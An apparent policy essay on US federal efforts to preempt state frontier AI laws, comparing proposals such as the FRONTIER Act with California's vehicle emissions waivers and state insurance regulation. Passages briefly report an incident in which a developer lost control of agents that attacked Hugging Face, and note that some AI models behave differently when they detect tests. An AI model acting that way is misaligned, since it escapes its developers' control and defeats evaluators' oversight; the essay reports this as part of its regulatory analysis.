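Much of the opposition came from Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May opposing the ban, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders in late June to remove it. The governors wanted to keep the laws they had signed on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, and Congress was offering no federal protection in exchange. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, was still alarmed a year later, calling the ban a "10-year lockout of anybody with enforcement authority and the will to use it" in NPR's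 *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect a state law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. But a state law would qualify for an exception only if it didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have spent most of the five years litigating that phrase. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and forced a vote on removing the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on July 1.

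That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed a moratorium in principle. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose them. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill would not include preemption.

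### Executive Order 14365

About a week later, on December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order gave tasks to federal agencies, which can do only what Congress or the Constitution allows.

#### The litigation task force

The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to National Law Review. Under the order, its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can ask a federal court to strike down a state law, but the order gives it no new legal argument for doing so.

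In its best-known case, the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. A federal civil rights statute lets the US attorney general join private suits over equal protection, and Colorado's discrimination rules gave the department an equal protection argument. SB 53 has no such rules. To challenge it, the task force would have to use the dormant Commerce Clause, which the Supreme Court's pork ruling made harder to use, or First Amendment arguments like xAI's. The task force does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

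#### The Commerce Department's list

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws. Listing a law doesn't invalidate it or stop the state from enforcing it, but the list helps determine which laws are referred to the task force and which states lose broadband money. National Law Review reported in May that Commerce had not finished its evaluation, and it is unclear whether the department has published one since.

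#### Broadband funds

The order makes states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for building networks. The administration estimates these funds at about $21 billion, roughly half the program, so the restriction is potentially the order's strongest tool.

The order's funding condition is also open to legal challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must state the conditions on federal grants clearly. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a president needed authorization from Congress to withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies. A state could point out that in July 2025 the Senate considered tying broadband money to AI laws and voted against it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast. It is unclear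 whether any state has lost money.

#### The FTC statement

The order asked the FTC to explain when a state law that makes a company alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The theory is that a state that requires a model to give a less accurate answer is requiring the company to deceive its customers, so the company can't obey both the state law and the federal ban.

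On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets the law, and courts wouldn't have to agree.

The proposal uses Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Governor Jared Polis had signed a replacement on May 14. The theory also has little to do with frontier safety. SB 53 doesn't require companies to change any answer a model gives.

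The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and it is doubtful that the commission's authority over communications extends to AI developers.

#### The legislative framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House followed up on the order by asking Congress, in a four-page framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended relying on existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told NPR that he would prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones, but that this proposal "does not earn the right to replace" the states' work.

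### The letter to Utah and other pressure on states

The administration has also pressured states without using legal power. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and to report incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have been able to sue.

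On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". Fiefia said the message gave no explanation. A White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it couldn't protect children, but didn't comment on the message.

A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Utah is the clearest case in which federal opposition alone seems to have stopped a state AI bill, though other objections could have contributed. The letter influenced Utah's Republican leaders because they had political reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican White House. The opposition did not keep Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

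Elsewhere the threat of preemption had less visible effect. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the executive order. She weakened it, but the industry had been lobbying for that anyway. Illinois enacted its audit requirement seven months after the order. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a veto request from the trade group CCIA, Broadband Breakfast reported. Colorado lawmakers narrowed their act after the federal government joined a lawsuit against it, but Governor Polis had wanted changes since 2024.

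Some Republican legislators also kept pursuing AI bills. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who has sponsored a chatbot safety bill, told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing. The threat may still have kept some legislators from introducing bills, which would be hard to detect. But there is no clear sign that it stopped any frontier AI bill that was introduced in a state run by Democrats.

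### From a freeze to the FRONTIER Act

The next attempt in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. The draft's requirements for safety plans and audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

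Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the tech industry would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. The warning was reasonable, because AI development and use are hard to separate. For example, if a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the ban regulates development.

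The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23.

#### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

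California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore continue, since the state based it on general consumer and nuisance law. SB 53's whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside the three areas. The word "new" leaves some doubt about the rest. It could mean duties that states impose after the act passes, which would spare SB 53 but block most of what California proposed in November. Or it could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, which fits better with the summary's list of targets.

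The summary also gives no end date for the ban on state duties, but in December, according to Keith, Fiefia was still describing it as a three-year ban.

#### What the act would build

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports and license auditors. On paper, this office would have more power and better information than any state has under its frontier law. The table draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

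| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company sets its own standards | The company writes it to meet federal minimum requirements |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable in every case |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Material a company redacts | The company keeps it | The under secretary gets an unredacted copy |
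| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend it temporarily |

This definition would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, even though nobody was hurt, because the company had lost control of its agents. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the attack when she and the other sponsors introduced the bill.

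The main duties apply to companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a type of auditor that California law already recognizes. The IVO would have continuing access to the company's records and staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the findings first.

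The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. No state frontier law sets such a standard for acceptable risk, but the IVO's standard could be lenient. Suppose a model is certain to produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million (1% × $50 billion), so an assessor who simply compared the two figures would approve the model. The definition also doesn't specify how to compare money with lives, or benefits to customers with harm to people who never used the model.

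If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require new findings.

States would keep a role in enforcement. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and could sue for the federal penalties. That would help states without a frontier law, such as Ohio. But a state couldn't sue over a violation while a Justice Department case about it was pending, and if the state had sued first, its case would pause when the department sued. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement could therefore prevent a state from pursuing the violation.

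### Floor preemption after the midterms

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal law and let more protective ones stand. She has not published the full text.

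Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't endorsed the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to the summary of that report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal floor might preserve little of current state law. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting and audits, so those parts of SB 53 could still be displaced. The floor would mostly protect future state rules, such as California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline.

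Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years is a large developer under SB 53 but not under the July bill. SB 53 is therefore stronger on coverage, but it is weaker on reporting deadlines. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, the developer might have to follow a mixture of both. Federal health privacy law sets a similar floor, and its regulations define what makes a state rule "more stringent". The FRONTIER Act would need such a definition to avoid years of litigation.

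The midterms make a floor more likely to pass the House and a ban on stronger state laws much less likely. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. To pass a bill, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes to end a filibuster, and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators. Trump has spent two years trying to reduce state authority over AI, so he may well refuse to sign a bill that protects it. He might accept a floor if the rest of the bill gave the industry something it wanted.

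If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, so supporters of preemption have more reason to compromise than the states do. Congress could also repeal a federal floor at any time, as it revoked California's vehicle emissions waivers in 2025.

### Who would do the supervising

The best argument for a single federal supervisor is that the federal government already has capabilities no state can easily get. It can test a model against classified information about nuclear weapons, and it has agreements to examine major models before their release. One well-paid team in Washington would also be easier to recruit than a small team in each of several states, and federal supervision would protect people in states that never pass a frontier law. Competition is another argument, and MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Houchin warning against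 "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

These arguments support creating a federal supervisor, which is a different step from preempting the states. The federal testing center has only $10 million a year and no permanent head. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for it through 2029, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of running the registration system. Trahan's summary mentions no money for the rest of the office.

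Even a well-funded office would need time to put the federal rules in place. Suppose the July bill became law on March 1, 2027. The under secretary would have until August 28 to write the main rules and open a channel for incident reports. Developers wouldn't need a published framework or an audit until March 1, 2028. The largest developers would get a further year to hire an IVO after the under secretary licensed one able to do the work, which could easily take until late 2028. If the ban on state duties applied from the first day, companies could go months without owing incident reports to anyone. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force.

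Oversight would also depend on one official, an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. An administration that disliked the law could leave the post empty or fill it with someone who wrote weak rules. State attorneys general could still sue, but only over breaches of the under secretary's rules.

If the 2025 moratorium had passed, it might so far have done less damage to supervision than its opponents feared. In Cal OES's view, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the state lawsuits rely on general laws that the moratorium would probably have spared. The greater damage would have come later, because states couldn't have used what they learned from the attack to write better laws.

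Three speakers debated these questions in Washington on December 1, and Keith reported their positions. Fiefia objected most to freezing state law, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division is hard to reconcile with his own Utah bill, which covers the same companies as SB 53, unless he sees the bill as a stopgap until Congress acts.

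Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said preemption wasn't an end in itself and that companies needed a "harmonized national approach". His main example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they have nothing to do with frontier models. On audits, he wanted lawmakers to decide first what an auditor would measure, and suggested drawing on international standards bodies.

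Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. He also doubted that existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to supervise AI, and thought a more unified federal structure might help. Neither he nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected Congress to act, but wasn't sure how broadly.

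## California's vehicle emissions regulator as a precedent

Congress faced a similar dispute over cars in 1967. It barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles but let California apply for an exception. The state has used that exception ever since to regulate carmakers in Detroit, Germany and Japan. Its regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), has staff, laboratories and powers that no state AI office yet has.

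### From smog to a state regulator

Los Angeles had its first recognized smog in the summer of 1943, according to the California Air Resources Board's *History*. People could see only three blocks, and their eyes and lungs burned. They blamed a nearby chemical plant, but the smog remained after the plant closed. In 1947 Los Angeles County set up the country's first air pollution control district, which targeted power plants and oil refineries, but the smog persisted.

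In the early 1950s, Arie Haagen-Smit, a Caltech chemist spending a year's leave at the district's laboratory, found that smog formed mainly when sunlight reacted with hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides (NOx), both of which are in car exhaust. Because he did this work in a public laboratory, California didn't depend on carmakers for the basic science.

According to the California State Archives' *Air Resources Board Records*, the legislature in 1959 ordered the state health department to set exhaust standards and created a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board. The country's first tailpipe standards followed in 1966. On August 30, 1967, 24 years after the state's first smog, Governor Ronald Reagan signed the act that merged the state's programs into CARB, and Haagen-Smit became its first chair.

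### The waiver in section 209

Other states were preparing to follow California, and the car industry wanted a single national standard. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes James Quigley, a federal health official, who imagined in 1965 how a carmaker would cope with different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania: "You would go out of your mind". Critics of state AI laws make much the same argument today.

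In 1967 Congress accepted the argument for every state except California. California's representatives won an exception for any state that had adopted vehicle emissions standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. According to a Senate report, the industry could cope with "only one potential variation".

The exception is now section 209 of the Clean Air Act. California first has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then holds a public hearing, and it must waive the ban unless it finds one of three defects:

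- California's determination was arbitrary.
- The state doesn't need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- Carmakers couldn't meet the standards in the time allowed, or only at excessive cost.

Whoever opposes the waiver bears the burden of proof. California has made more than 100 requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024), and EPA has granted nearly all of them. EPA rejected parts of some early requests, but GAO's *Clean Air Act* identifies a 2008 decision on greenhouse gases as the first outright denial.

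In that decision, EPA (2008) found that California didn't need greenhouse gas standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions, because these gases spread evenly around the world, unlike local pollution such as smog. The agency reversed itself in 2009 under a new president, withdrew a later greenhouse gas waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

Even when EPA was sympathetic to California, it could be slow to approve the state's standards. The National Research Council found that California asked for a waiver in August 1990 for its rules on onboard diagnostic systems, which applied to cars starting with the 1994 model year, and got it in October 1996. EPA approved another set of standards, for 1996 to 1998 models, in August 1999.

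### Section 177 and the second set of rules

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, because many of them couldn't meet federal air quality targets without cleaner cars. The U.S. Code section *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* requires a state's standards to be identical to California's and to give manufacturers at least two years' notice. A 1990 amendment forbids states from doing anything that would force a manufacturer to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and the federal one.

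New York can therefore choose between two sets of standards but can't write its own, and it doesn't need EPA's approval to choose California's. By 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for 40.2 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023, according to CARB estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service.

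A carmaker facing that much demand may find it cheaper to build every car to the stricter standard. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules through large markets the "California effect", after the state's car standards. The "Sacramento Effect", IAPP's name for states copying SB 53, applies the idea to AI. But states copy SB 53 voluntarily, so New York could take most of California's text and still change the reporting deadline, a change that Section 177 would have forbidden.

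### Staff, money and laboratories

CARB has far more resources than any state AI office. The enacted 2025–26 budget gave it $841 million and about 2,079 posts, according to the State of California's *Environmental Protection*. Of this money, $527 million was for running the agency, and most of the rest was for grants. About 1,183 of the posts were for work on vehicles and other mobile sources of pollution.

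The staffing tables for the governor's 2026–27 proposal, in the California Department of Finance's *Environmental Protection*, show where the people work. These are the four units closest to vehicle regulation, though the enforcement staff also cover other kinds of pollution:

| Unit | Posts filled in 2024–25 | Posts proposed for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Source Control | 189 | 230 |
| Enforcement | 188 | 213 |
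| Mobile Source Laboratory | 151 | 173 |
| Emissions Certification and Compliance | 117 | 134 |

The laboratory's 173 posts include 57 air resources engineers, 25 emission test specialists and six heavy truck drivers. CARB hires these engineers on ordinary state pay scales, which reach about $142,000 a year.

For SB 53, the governor proposed ten posts and $2.8 million in 2026–27, mostly for lawyers and analysts. CARB's mobile source program has 1,183 posts, and both its staff and its operating money are about 118 times as large. It also regulates far more products, including trucks, ships and lawnmowers, so a state would need far fewer people to supervise five to ten AI companies. But CARB's laboratory alone has more than 40 posts for each of the three or four engineers that SB 53 probably needs.

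Hardly any of CARB's budget comes from the state's general tax fund, which supplied $3.2 million in 2025–26. Vehicle fees and pollution charges pay for much of the rest. The Certification Compliance Fund, which collects fees from manufacturers whose products CARB certifies, supplied $64.3 million, up from $15.9 million two years earlier. New York's AI office can also charge the companies it oversees, but Cal OES can't.

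#### Approval before sale

A manufacturer must get certification from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) before it sells a new model in California. The manufacturer runs the car through a standard driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory, measures the exhaust and submits the results to CARB, which can repeat the test itself. A 1973 photograph in the Los Angeles Times shows CARB technicians collecting a new car's exhaust in bags for analysis.

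CARB can also test cars already on the road, require companies to report defects and order recalls. It has fined manufacturers since its early years. Chrysler paid $328,400 in a pollution case in 1975 (roughly $2 million in today's money), according to a headline in the Los Angeles Times' *California Air Resources Board*. By comparison, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

### How Volkswagen cheated, and who noticed

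CARB had all these powers when Volkswagen began selling diesel cars with cheating software in 2008, but it didn't catch the company for years. The software detected laboratory tests from signals such as steering wheel position and speed. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and weakened them on the road. CARB and EPA certified the cars year after year because the cars passed the tests. Routine checks of cars already in use didn't reveal a problem either.

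The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, uncovered it by accident. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University center that did the testing, the ICCT wanted to use cars that met the stricter American rules to show European lawmakers that diesels could run cleanly. The center proposed a study costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

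Between March and May 2013 the researchers drove three diesel cars in California with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. They drove one nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how they also tested two of the cars at CARB's own laboratory in El Monte, where both met the standard.

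On the road, however, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The standard was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted up to about 2.5 grams per mile. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the measuring equipment or the roads.

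#### CARB's tests and the admission

The researchers submitted their report to the ICCT on May 15, 2014, and CARB opened an investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it offered a voluntary recall to update the software. CARB tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that the update had helped only a little.

CARB's engineers then changed the laboratory test, repeating one part of the standard cycle instead of running the whole cycle once. NOx emissions rose as the test went on, which none of Volkswagen's explanations could account for. CARB and EPA refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On September 3, 2015, nearly sixteen months after the university's report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a "defeat device".

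The regulator's refusal to certify Volkswagen's new diesels mattered as much as its engineering work. Volkswagen had answered questions for more than a year without telling the truth, and it confessed when it risked losing a year's diesel sales. California's attorney general has no such leverage over OpenAI and has to go to court if he thinks the company's answers to his subpoenas are inadequate.

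#### The settlement

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle claims by car owners, the federal government and California. Up to $10 billion was for buying back or repairing about 475,000 cars and compensating their owners. Another $2.7 billion was for reducing NOx pollution, and $2 billion for promoting zero-emission vehicles, including $800 million in California. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion more in criminal and civil penalties.

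California collected much smaller separate penalties, about $154 million for CARB and $86 million for the attorney general. The attorney general sued partly under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI. CARB's evidence was essential to the case, but most of the money came from settlements that also involved car owners and the federal government. A state that sues an AI developer without federal support probably can't expect to recover nearly as much.

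### The waivers Congress cancelled

In 2025 Congress cancelled three of California's waivers. They covered the rule that all new cars sold in the state must be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids by 2035, a requirement to sell more zero-emission trucks, and NOx limits for heavy-duty engines.

Congress canceled the waivers using the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn a recent agency rule without a Senate filibuster. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. Whether a waiver counts as a rule is doubtful. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that EPA had consistently held that waivers weren't rules under federal administrative law. In 2025 Congress's audit office and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that the Congressional Review Act didn't cover waivers, but the Senate voted to cancel them anyway. President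 Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12.

California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the act. To win, they must overcome the act's bar on judicial review of actions taken under it. It is unclear whether the court has ruled, but no ruling appears to have restored the waivers, so California still can't enforce the three sets of standards. Section 209 and the state's older waivers remain. The 2025–26 budget gave CARB eight more posts to handle the legal response to federal actions.

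States that had copied the cancelled standards lost them too, because section 177 covers only standards with a waiver. This arrangement spares carmakers a patchwork of state rules, but it also lets Congress disable the rules of more than a dozen states by cancelling California's waiver. The frontier AI laws are less exposed to this risk. If a court struck down SB 53, New York's and Illinois's laws would still be in force, though a similar challenge might succeed against them.

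### Measuring exhaust and measuring AI risk

Regulators can measure NOx in grams per mile, and two competent laboratories testing the same car should get similar results. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that an AI model will help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. CARB could set a limit and leave carmakers to work out how to meet it. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish their own standards and follow them.

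Volkswagen's fraud makes the difference look a little smaller. Precise emissions measurements were useless for years because the cars' software detected the test, and some AI models also behave differently when they detect one. CARB responded by varying the test until the results stopped making sense, which would be a reasonable approach for AI evaluators too. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheating software and could eventually admit to it. An AI model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone at the company intending it, so there may be nobody who can make a similar admission.

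Outsiders could check Volkswagen's emissions cheaply because anyone could get hold of a car and drive it. A small grant could pay for a similar study of a released AI model, but a university can't obtain an unreleased one to test.

### Cars on sale and models in the lab

CARB's strongest power applies at the point of sale. This works for cars because an unsold car in a factory pollutes very little, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale. Even if California had required developers to get a certificate before release, OpenAI could have run the test that led to the attack without one. To cover such incidents, the state would have to require approval before dangerous internal tests or inspect the places where companies run them.

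Recalls should be easier for AI than for cars. Volkswagen had to persuade hundreds of thousands of owners to bring in their cars, whereas an AI developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours. A recall is impossible only if the developer has published the model's weights.

Frontier AI also changes faster than cars do. Section 177 gives carmakers two years' notice, which suits a product that takes years to design. Frontier developers may release several models in that time, so a rule about a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. CARB's methods would transfer better if the state set the general duty in law and let technical staff update the tests.

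### Whether AI regulation needs a waiver

California needs a waiver to set its own vehicle emissions standards because federal law otherwise bans them. No such ban exists for frontier AI, so the state doesn't need federal permission to enforce SB 53. Congress also has no waiver to cancel by a simple majority. It could normally displace state AI laws only by passing a statute that could survive a filibuster.

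A waiver would become useful if Congress banned state frontier laws. Congress could copy the 1967 compromise and exempt states that had acted before a certain date. A cutoff at the end of 2026 would cover California, New York and Illinois, and a version of section 177 could let other states adopt one of their laws word for word. Developers would face at most four sets of rules, including the federal one. Unlike a federal floor, this would stop any other state from writing a new law, even a better one.

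If the exception required states to show "compelling and extraordinary conditions", an administration could refuse California a waiver on the same ground as in 2008, because an escaped model threatens Ohio as much as California. California could answer that most of the companies are there, but that is an argument about who is best placed to regulate, and the test in section 209 is local need.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for cars. California's 1990 request on diagnostic systems took six years, and AI developers would have retired the models covered by a rule long before then. The National Research Council suggested that EPA could approve uncontroversial requests provisionally unless someone objected, and noted that four of the eight most recent full requests had drawn no important criticism. For AI, Congress could go further and make a waiver take effect automatically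 after, say, 60 days unless the federal agency gave reasons for refusing it.

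## State insurance regulation as a model of coordination

Insurers can face fifty sets of rules because Congress left their regulation to the states, rather than limiting the states to a choice between two standards as it did for car emissions. Nearly 6,000 insurance companies operate in the United States, many of them nationwide, and no federal agency licenses them or checks that they can pay claims. State regulators have built institutions to share that work, which suggests one way for states to supervise AI developers together.

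### How insurance stayed with the states

In the 1860s, Virginia required insurers from other states to deposit bonds with its treasurer to get a license. Samuel Paul, an agent for several New York fire insurers, sold a policy without a license, and a court fined him $50. He argued that the state was interfering with interstate commerce. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that an insurance policy was a local contract and not commerce.

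Insurance remained a state matter for the next 75 years. Then the Justice Department prosecuted an association of nearly 200 fire insurers for fixing prices in six southern states. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the Court held that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce after all, so federal antitrust law applied. States feared that courts would strike down their insurance laws and taxes.

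Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which keeps a general federal statute from overriding a state's insurance law unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". It also exempted insurers from much of antitrust law where states regulated them, though health insurers lost most of that exemption in 2021. In *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946), the Court upheld a South Carolina tax that only out-of-state insurers paid, because Congress can permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. A similar statute for frontier AI would remove one of the main constitutional objections to state laws.

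Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, an insurance commissioner could argue that a federal ban on state AI laws wouldn't apply to insurance rules unless Congress mentioned insurance. Even so, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) told congressional leaders in a letter that it strongly opposed a broad moratorium. It repeated its opposition to preemption in March 2026, citing the act, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. The act doesn't protect SB 53, because training a frontier model isn't the business of insurance.

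### What the NAIC does

State officials founded the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private nonprofit, in 1871. Its members are the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It employs roughly 500 people and spends well over $100 million a year. State dues cover only a small part of that. Most of the rest comes from the fees insurers pay to file their data and from sales of services and publications.

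The NAIC can't make law. It has written more than 200 model laws, regulations and guidelines, but each legislature decides whether to pass a model law and can change the text. Technical rules spread faster because state statutes generally require insurers to follow the current version of the NAIC's accounting manual and capital instructions. On August 14, 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), the association adopted new capital charges, effective at the end of that year, for life insurers that hold certain securities backed by pools of loans. States could keep AI testing standards up to date in the same way, though legislatures would be giving a private body real influence.

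#### Accreditation

In 1990 a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell blamed weak state supervision for a series of costly insurer failures. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which wanted to avoid federal regulation, began accrediting state insurance departments that year. A review team visits each department every five years to check that it has the required laws, enough qualified staff and sound procedures for examining insurers. All fifty states are now accredited.

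The NAIC can't fine a state that fails to meet its accreditation standards. But other states don't have to accept an unaccredited department's examinations, and can send their own examiners to that state's insurers at the companies' expense. Insurers therefore have a reason to lobby for a well-run regulator in their home state. This pressure doesn't always work. New York lost its accreditation in 1993 because its legislature hadn't passed some of the required laws, but the state continued to supervise many of the country's largest insurers.

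#### Dividing the work

The state where an insurer is chartered is mainly responsible for checking that it can pay claims. Every state where the company sells policies still licenses it, oversees its local prices and policy wording, and handles complaints. When a group owns insurers chartered in several states, the regulators choose a lead state to coordinate supervision of the group. The choice depends on factors such as where the group's largest companies are and which department has the most expertise.

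The NAIC also runs the shared databases. Analysts in any state can look up an insurer's accounts, and companies send proposed prices and policy forms to the states through one electronic system. A committee of experienced regulators reviews troubled insurers of national importance and questions the home state about its response. This guards against a department that is too lenient or has missed a problem.

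### One insurer's year

Suppose that an auto insurer chartered in Iowa sells policies in 30 states. Its parent also owns insurers in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Iowa is the lead state for the group. A typical year looks like this:

| When | What the insurer does | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Files its annual accounts, capital calculation and an actuary's opinion on its reserves | Iowa first, then any state where it sells |
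| April 30 | Reports data on claims, complaints and cancelled policies | Each state, for its own customers |
| May 15, August 15 and November 15 | Files quarterly accounts | Iowa's analysts |
| June 1 | Files audited accounts | Iowa and the other states |
| Once during the year | The group sends its own assessment of its risks | Iowa, as lead state |
| Whenever it changes prices | Files the new prices, and in some states waits for approval | Each state affected |

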